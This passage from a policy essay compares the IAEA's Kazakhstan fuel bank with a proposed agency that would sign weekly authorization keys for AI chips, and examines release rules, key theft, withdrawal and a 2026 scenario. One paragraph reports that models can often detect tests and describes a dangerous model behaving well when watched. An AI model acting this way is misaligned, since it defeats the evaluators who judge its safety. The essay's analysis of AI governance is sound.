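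The sponsors avoided a fight by dropping the condition that opponents feared most. Under the 2010 plan, a state can qualify for the uranium without giving up enrichment or plans for it, so the bank can discourage enrichment only by making it look unnecessary. John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, doubted that anyone would use the bank. He said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010) that nobody had explained why governments that had refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the Agency. His objection is weaker against a stock that the Agency already owns, but those governments can still obstruct delivery.

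### Thirteen years to the first delivery

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site when the Board voted, and it made the offer formal in July 2011. The Board approved the host agreement in June 2015. The warehouse, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, opened in August 2017. The French company Orano delivered the first uranium in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the rest later that year. The project had taken thirteen years from the pledge, even though no Board member had voted against it, whereas a chip-key treaty would face opponents.

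The Agency owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan runs the warehouse, and Kazakh law governs its safety and security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the Agency also signed transit agreements with Russia and China. Even after the Director General approves a sale, at least two governments must let the uranium through.

The stock is uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, in 60 steel cylinders. It would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor. At close to 5 percent enrichment, it contains about three tonnes of uranium-235, or forty significant quantities. All of it is in one building, although the Statute requires the Agency to spread its stocks. The amount is small by industrial standards, since the plant once held more than ten times as much for its own production.

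The stock needs maintenance even when idle. The cylinders were due for recertification in 2023, and the usual method would have required removing each one, emptying it and testing it with water under pressure. Specialists instead checked them in place with ultrasound, 24 in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, according to the Kazakh newspaper *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026). The donations pay for this work. The IAEA said in 2015 that they would last ten years, but in 2019 Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* put the figure at twenty.

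### How a release works

The IAEA publishes the conditions for buying from the bank. In order, a purchase would go as follows:

1. Exceptional circumstances cut off the low enriched uranium for a member state's power reactor. The state fails to replace it on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The state applies to the Director General. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium, which excludes the five nuclear-weapon states and India.
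3. The Director General checks the state's record. The Agency's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that the state diverted no declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue there.
4. If the state meets every condition, the Director General approves the sale and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote.
5. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It promises to use the uranium only for reactor fuel, and not to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the Agency agrees.
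6. The plant sends the cylinders by rail to a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel, and the Agency buys replacements.

The fuel bank guarantees that uranium is available but not that it is cheap, so a buyer in a shortage would pay the shortage price. This is partly because the Board did not want the bank to distort the commercial market.

The Board stays out of individual sales because its members might include the governments that had cut off the applicant's fuel, and they could then block the remedy too. The Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov gives this reason in Yudin's volume for the similar rule for Angarsk, and it also applies to an agency holding chip keys. The rule for the Agency's bank still leaves those governments an indirect way to block a sale, because a Board majority could make the applicant ineligible by opening a safeguards inquiry into it.

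Goldschmidt, the former head of safeguards, doubted that a Director General could apply such criteria. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (Goldschmidt, 2009), he pointed out that the Agency does not know what fuel contracts contain. When a supplier and a buyer disagree about who broke a contract, three arbitrators usually decide, which can take years. He also wanted the Agency to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared nuclear work in the applicant state, and preferably to require the Additional Protocol. The Board tightened the draft by requiring a comprehensive agreement, but added neither condition.

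Ukraine has probably come closest to the situation the bank was meant for. It used to buy much of its reactor fuel from Russia and stopped after the 2022 invasion, but it did not need the bank because the American company Westinghouse took over the supply. If Ukraine had applied, the rule, read literally, would have disqualified it, because the Board has repeatedly discussed safeguards there since Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant. A sensible Director General would surely have read the rule more generously, but fixed criteria are supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Buterin's proposed triggers for a pause would need the same kind of interpretation.

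No state has drawn on the bank, as far as is publicly known. The plant's spokeswoman said in August 2024 that nobody had asked for uranium (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024), and all 60 cylinders were still there in January 2026. The Secretariat had expected few requests, and a memorandum that Horner quotes calls the bank "designed to be used rarely".

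### A last resort and a weekly signature

The fuel bank and an authorization key share a legal design. In both, governments would set the criteria in advance, and one official could apply them without asking a board each time. But the circumstances of the decision are very different.

| | Fuel bank | Authorization key |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a favourable decision | One state whose other suppliers have all failed | Every owner of industrial AI chips |
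| Decisions in seven years | None so far | 364 |
| Time available | Usually months, because a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings | One week |
| Effect of doing nothing | The uranium stays in the warehouse | The chips stop |
| Effect of a wrong refusal | One country may have to shut a reactor | Industrial AI stops worldwide |
| Effect of a wrong approval | Uranium goes to a state where inspectors can still check it | A dangerous system gets another week of computing |

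The bank's default, keeping the uranium, is also the safe choice. A Director General who is unsure about an application can ask for more documents while the applicant's reactor runs on the fuel already inside it, but an agency holding chip authorization keys could not wait in this way.

Governments accepted the bank because donors paid for it, no state has to use it, and exporters lose no sales. A plutonium store would have given an international official control over owners' access to their property, and governments could not agree on one even though the Statute already gave the IAEA the legal power to run it. An agency holding authorization keys would have similar control over owners' use of their AI chips, and would exercise it every week. The failed plutonium talks of 1978 to 1982 are therefore better evidence of how governments would receive a key holder than the 2010 vote to approve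 the fuel bank.

### What an unused power can prove

The bank's seven years provide two kinds of evidence. The first concerns safekeeping, which the Agency and its host have practised every day. No theft or leak has come to light, but that alone proves little. By the usual statistical standard, seven clean years rule out only a risk of serious loss above about 35 percent a year, because at that level such a record would still occur about 5 percent of the time. The locks, the inspections and the difficulty of carrying off cylinders that weigh more than a tonne are much better reasons for confidence. None of these would help much with a secret key, which a thief can copy without removing anything.

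The second kind concerns decisions about release, and there have been none. It is therefore unknown whether a Director General would turn down an ally, approve a sale that a large contributor opposed, or finish the paperwork before a reactor ran out of fuel. Supporters can reply that a reserve, like insurance, may be useful without being drawn on if it persuades countries not to build enrichment plants. That may be true, but no government is known to have dropped such a plan because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment before the Board had approved the bank.

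A key holder could test its reliability before anyone depended on it by signing practice messages that controlled no chips. To show with 95 percent confidence that it missed fewer than one week in a hundred, it would need nearly six years (299 weeks) without a miss. Showing that it missed fewer than one in a thousand would take almost 58 years. Practice would test the machines and staff routines, but not how the agency's head would respond if a government wanted a particular answer.

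Iran's uranium might be a harder test of the IAEA as custodian. In May 2026 Grossi told the *Financial Times* that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium if the United States and Iran reached a deal, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*. Specialists cited by the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* said that highly enriched uranium would need a legal framework, building and funding separate from the fuel bank's. Under such a deal the Agency might have to decide when, if ever, Iran could have its material back, while both the United States and Iran pressed it for an answer. The two countries had not reached a deal by November.

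## What carries over from inspecting to holding keys

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a body that sets standards, inspects and reports. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The IAEA functions she lists from proposals in these works include promoting safe use, doing technical research and performing safeguards, but not holding authorization keys. The IAEA has never held such keys, so anyone who cites its record in favour of a key-holding agency is applying that record to a different job.

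### The Agency's reputation in writing on AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the most favorable use of the IAEA's record. One of its eight authors is Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computation, using limits built into chips, a global chip register, and controls on production and export. It calls the IAEA's verification "a vital role model" because inspections, cameras, swabs and nuclear material accounting together make cheating detectable.

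They give the Agency too much credit for uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s, since an exile group publicly revealed the Natanz plant before inspectors visited it. They also cite North Korea as a "powerful" state that the system could not control, which is odd because it is one of the poorest and most isolated countries in the world.

Belfield lists the claim that the IAEA has already failed among three common criticisms. He answers it in one sentence, saying that most assessments find the Agency "remarkably successful" at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. None of these achievements involves stopping anyone. His only citation is a survey by Maas and Villalobos, which catalogues proposals for AI institutions and does not evaluate nuclear safeguards. The Agency's measurements in Iraq and Iran support part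 of his claim, but its poor record of finding hidden sites without a tip does not.

Belfield's other two replies are stronger. Critics say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that tests of each new generation of models will produce evidence they could agree on. In September 2024 he hoped that a network of national AI safety institutes would run these tests together, but Rost reports that the network has since weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing. Critics also say that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that training it depends heavily on physical infrastructure, and that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power.

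Rost rates the IAEA on six requirements for legitimate authority, using a scale from "failing" to "strong". The Agency is strong on accountability and on leaving national governments the work they can do themselves, and adequate on legitimacy and resilience. It is strained on its capacity to correct violators and on protecting weaker states from arbitrary power. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's judgements. The strong rating for accountability seems generous, given that the Board took 67 months over Iran's undeclared sites. Rost acknowledges the delay but gives credit because the procedure exists and has been used. A key holder that signed weekly and took as long would have signed about 290 times before it reached a view.

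In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said that a comprehensive AI ban would be practically impossible to verify because advanced work is secret, users are numerous and AI spreads easily into other systems, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). His comment is one academic's view, not a Russian negotiating position. His reasons are stronger objections to policing everyone's use of AI than to inspecting a limited number of very large data centres. A few weeks earlier Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the OPCW, had taken the opposite side in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

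*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closer to Buterin's scheme. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants a multilateral body like the IAEA to oversee chips that regularly report whether they comply with its rules. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability but keep running. He also cites a 2025 proposal by another Robinson for the United States and China to negotiate a first version of such an agency by 2028.

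The closest historical parallel to a key holder in Hatz's review is Baruch's 1946 plan for international ownership of nuclear materials. Governments discussed it seriously for a few years. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one interpretation Hatz reports, because it would have made American dominance permanent. China could make the same objection to a pause in AI development that began while the United States was ahead. The IAEA, which governments created in 1957, had much weaker powers, and its record is the one people now cite.

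### Counting chips and judging models

The nuclear analogy holds up best for counting chips, which, like uranium, are physical, expensive and made by few suppliers. Ansari matches several IAEA practices to AI equivalents, such as material accounts to a chip registry and environmental sampling to power monitoring, and judges that governments could deploy physical inspection now. But chips give off no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them, and inspectors would depend more than the IAEA does on serial numbers, sales records and visits.

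A key holder also has to decide whether a danger justifies a stop, and counting chips cannot settle that. The amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. If the computation needed halved every year, for example, a legal limit set in 2026 would by 2029 admit models as capable as those that had needed eight times the limit in 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever tests show that models can do more with less computation, which would make the limit depend on someone's judgement of the models.

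Those tests have a weakness that a radiation detector does not. As Rost points out, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can tell with up to 80 percent accuracy when they are being tested. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test exposes a dangerous model nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If a dangerous model recognised 80 percent of tests and behaved well in all of those, the test would expose it only 18 percent of the time. A clean result would then lower the chance only to about 8 percent, even if the inspectors did their work correctly.

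Rost adds that measuring isotopes doesn't require an inspector to be as capable as the thing he inspects, but judging a model's abilities may. The IAEA's experience is therefore good evidence that an international body could check whether the locks are still on the chips, but poor evidence that it would know when to use the locks.

The locks are also much less mature than the inspections. Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research, and puts cryptographic control shared between several parties in the lowest category, "speculative". Development would take between 18 months and four years, and wide deployment another four years. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes it possible to impose such locks, will have eroded by about 2032 in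 the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one.

### One signature for every country

Governments argue over why the IAEA's Board reports one state to the Security Council and not another. Most designs for an AI agency would lead to the same argument. Al Ramiah and colleagues would revoke the compute licences of violators. Gomes would suspend a violator's certification and then refer serious cases to a higher body, as the Board does. He warns that governments could use control over chips for "politically motivated denial of computing access".

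Buterin's universal signature would remove this motive, but it would also make a board slower to refuse. The IAEA took years to find a small state in non-compliance, even though such a finding does almost no harm to the other members. A board that hesitates over diplomatic embarrassment would presumably hesitate more if refusing would stop its own members' machines.

The universal signature also affects countries unequally. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. If both sat on a board of 35 governments, the other 33 countries would have at most a tenth of the computing that a pause would stop. A pause would hurt them too, because they would lose services they rent from American and Chinese companies. But their interests would differ sharply from those of the two leaders,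 and their votes on stopping the chips could depend on how they view American and Chinese power.

Gomes's remedy for abuse is to require several parties to agree before anyone can restrict a chip. Buterin's rule requires three bodies to sign before the chips can run, whereas a three-body version of Gomes's rule would require all three to agree before the chips could be restricted. The table assumes that the bodies act independently, and that each has a 50 percent chance of wanting to stop the chips in a dangerous week and a 1 percent chance of wrongly wanting to in a safe week.

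| Rule | Chips stop in a dangerous week | Chips stop in a safe week |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to let chips run | 87.5% | 3% |
| All three must agree to restrict chips | 12.5% | 0.0001% |

Governments worried about sovereignty would choose the second rule. It is also closer to IAEA practice, since the Agency needs a majority to act and otherwise carries on as before. A treaty that started from Buterin's design could move towards this rule during negotiation and lose most of its ability to pause anything.

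### Stopping the countries that pay

The IAEA has been hardest on states that provide little of its money. Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq could not damage its budget, and the United States, which could, wanted the Agency to press them. In an AI pause, the states an agency most needed to restrain would also be its largest funders. The United States and China together owe about 44 percent of the IAEA's dues. They would owe the same share to a new agency funded on the same scale, and would own around 90 percent of the large computing clusters it could stop.

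The IAEA's record gives very little evidence of how an agency holding chip authorization keys would behave. Under voluntary-offer agreements, the IAEA inspects only a few sites in the five nuclear-weapon states, so it has never had to decide whether to make a serious finding that would harm its largest contributor's most valuable industry.

The money at stake would also be far larger than the dues. Belfield expects the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If one such site cost $200 billion and its equipment lasted five years, every idle week would waste about $770 million, or roughly six years of US dues to the IAEA. A government facing losses that large would be unlikely to stop at paying its dues late. It could offer to double the agency's budget, or fund a rival body whose signature the chips would also accept.

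Belfield's main incentive for obedience, access to imported chips, is weakest for these same two countries. An agency that relied on it would have real power only over the countries that own the remaining tenth.

### When a refusal cannot be ignored

Governments that dislike a safeguards finding have usually ignored it or obstructed the inspectors. Iran removed cameras, and North Korea expelled inspectors. Neither had a reason to attack the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, because nothing there could change a finding once it was published. A government denied a signature for its chips would have a reason to attack the agency responsible, because it would know who held the key and could produce the signature itself by taking it.

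Three keys give less protection against this than they appear to. If one body refuses while the other two keep signing, a government needs to seize only the refusing body's key. The chips cannot distinguish a signature made under duress from a lawful one. The other two bodies could refuse in protest, but they would have just decided that no pause was needed, and governments would be pressing them not to change their minds.

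An attacker who wants the chips to stop would destroy the key instead. A state or armed group with few AI chips could do enormous damage to richer countries this way. Spare copies protect against destruction but make theft easier. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, keeping three copies instead of one would cut the yearly chance of losing them all from 1 percent to one in a million, but raise the chance that a thief obtained one from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Splitting the key, so that a thief needs several pieces, would ease this trade-off but require more people to be present and willing every week.

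Governments could also evade a refusal without violence. Gomes concedes that chips made before the locks existed would keep working for years. He also cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters on machines spread across several continents. Such models are small by current standards, but a long pause would give people a strong reason to improve this method.

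A government's quickest way out of a chip-key treaty might be to withdraw lawfully. Article X of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets any party leave on three months' notice, which Rost counts as a weakness. If a chip-key treaty copied that clause, a government could give notice on the day the agency first refused to sign and be legally free to unlock its chips after thirteen missed weekly signatures. Buterin's pause would require between 52 and 104 missed signatures. To prevent an early exit, the drafters would have to suspend the right to withdraw during a pause, and the United States and China would probably find that harder to accept than the inspections.

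### The IAEA's 2026 with a weekly signature

This example is invented, but its dates are real. Suppose the IAEA, with the Board, budget and Director General it had in 2026, was one of Buterin's three signers and the OPCW was another. A signature was due every Friday, and staff signed unless a majority of the Board voted to withhold it. Sites in Iran that inspectors could not enter represent data centres they could not enter. There were 49 Fridays from 2 January to 4 December.

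| Fridays | Number | What was happening | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January to 27 February | 9 | Inspectors could visit most undamaged sites in Iran but no bombed ones | Wrongful continuation, from a few closed sites |
| 6 March to 5 June | 14 | War began on 28 February and all inspection in Iran stopped | Wrongful continuation, from a whole country out of sight |
| 12 June to 14 August | 10 | The Agency was cutting costs after its cash warning, and polling for the UN post began on 30 July | Wrongful continuation, from fewer checks and a candidate who needed to avoid vetoes |
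| 21 August to 4 September | 3 | The date on which money was due to run out had passed | Wrongful stop, if staff or suppliers went unpaid |
| 11 September to 27 November | 12 | The Board split over Iran, eleven members changed, and nine more polls took place or were in prospect | Wrongful continuation, from a divided board and a campaigning head |
| 4 December | 1 | The OPCW had told its divisions to pause operations from 1 December | Wrongful stop, because all three must sign |

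On this reading, the main risk was wrongful continuation on 45 of the 49 Fridays and a wrongful stop on the other four. These are counts of exposed weeks, not probabilities. Most of the 45 would have been harmless, since the illustration includes no evidence that a dangerous system existed.

How much a gap in inspections matters also depends on which country it covers. Iran has a negligible share of the world's AI chips, so losing sight of it for most of the year would matter much less to a key holder than it does to the IAEA. A similar gap in China would have hidden about 15 percent of the world's cluster performance from inspectors, and one in the United States about three-quarters.

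By Friday 6 March, the United States and Israel had been bombing Iran for six days. Buterin's scheme covers military data centres, so the Agency's signature that day would have kept the attackers' AI hardware running, and a refusal would have switched off a weapon in the middle of a war. Iran would certainly have demanded a refusal. It would almost certainly have lost, because only three members voted against the Western resolution on Iran that June. But no IAEA report has ever affected fighting so directly, and the Agency could not have made many such decisions and still credibly claimed to be a neutral technical body.

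If the default had been that staff could sign only when inspectors had access to every declared site, they could not have issued any of the 49 signatures, or those of the previous six months, because the bombed sites had been closed since June 2025. If the Director General had decided alone, the result would have depended on Grossi, who from 30 July faced repeated polls in which the United States and China each had a potential veto. He might still have refused, but he would have known that refusing would stop both countries' chips a few days before they next voted on him.

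The two organisations' finances account for the four Fridays on which the chips would have been most likely to stop by accident. The August danger passed. The OPCW's pause on 1 December is harder to dismiss, because whether the chips ran on 4 December would have depended on whether an official in The Hague classed signing as an operational activity.
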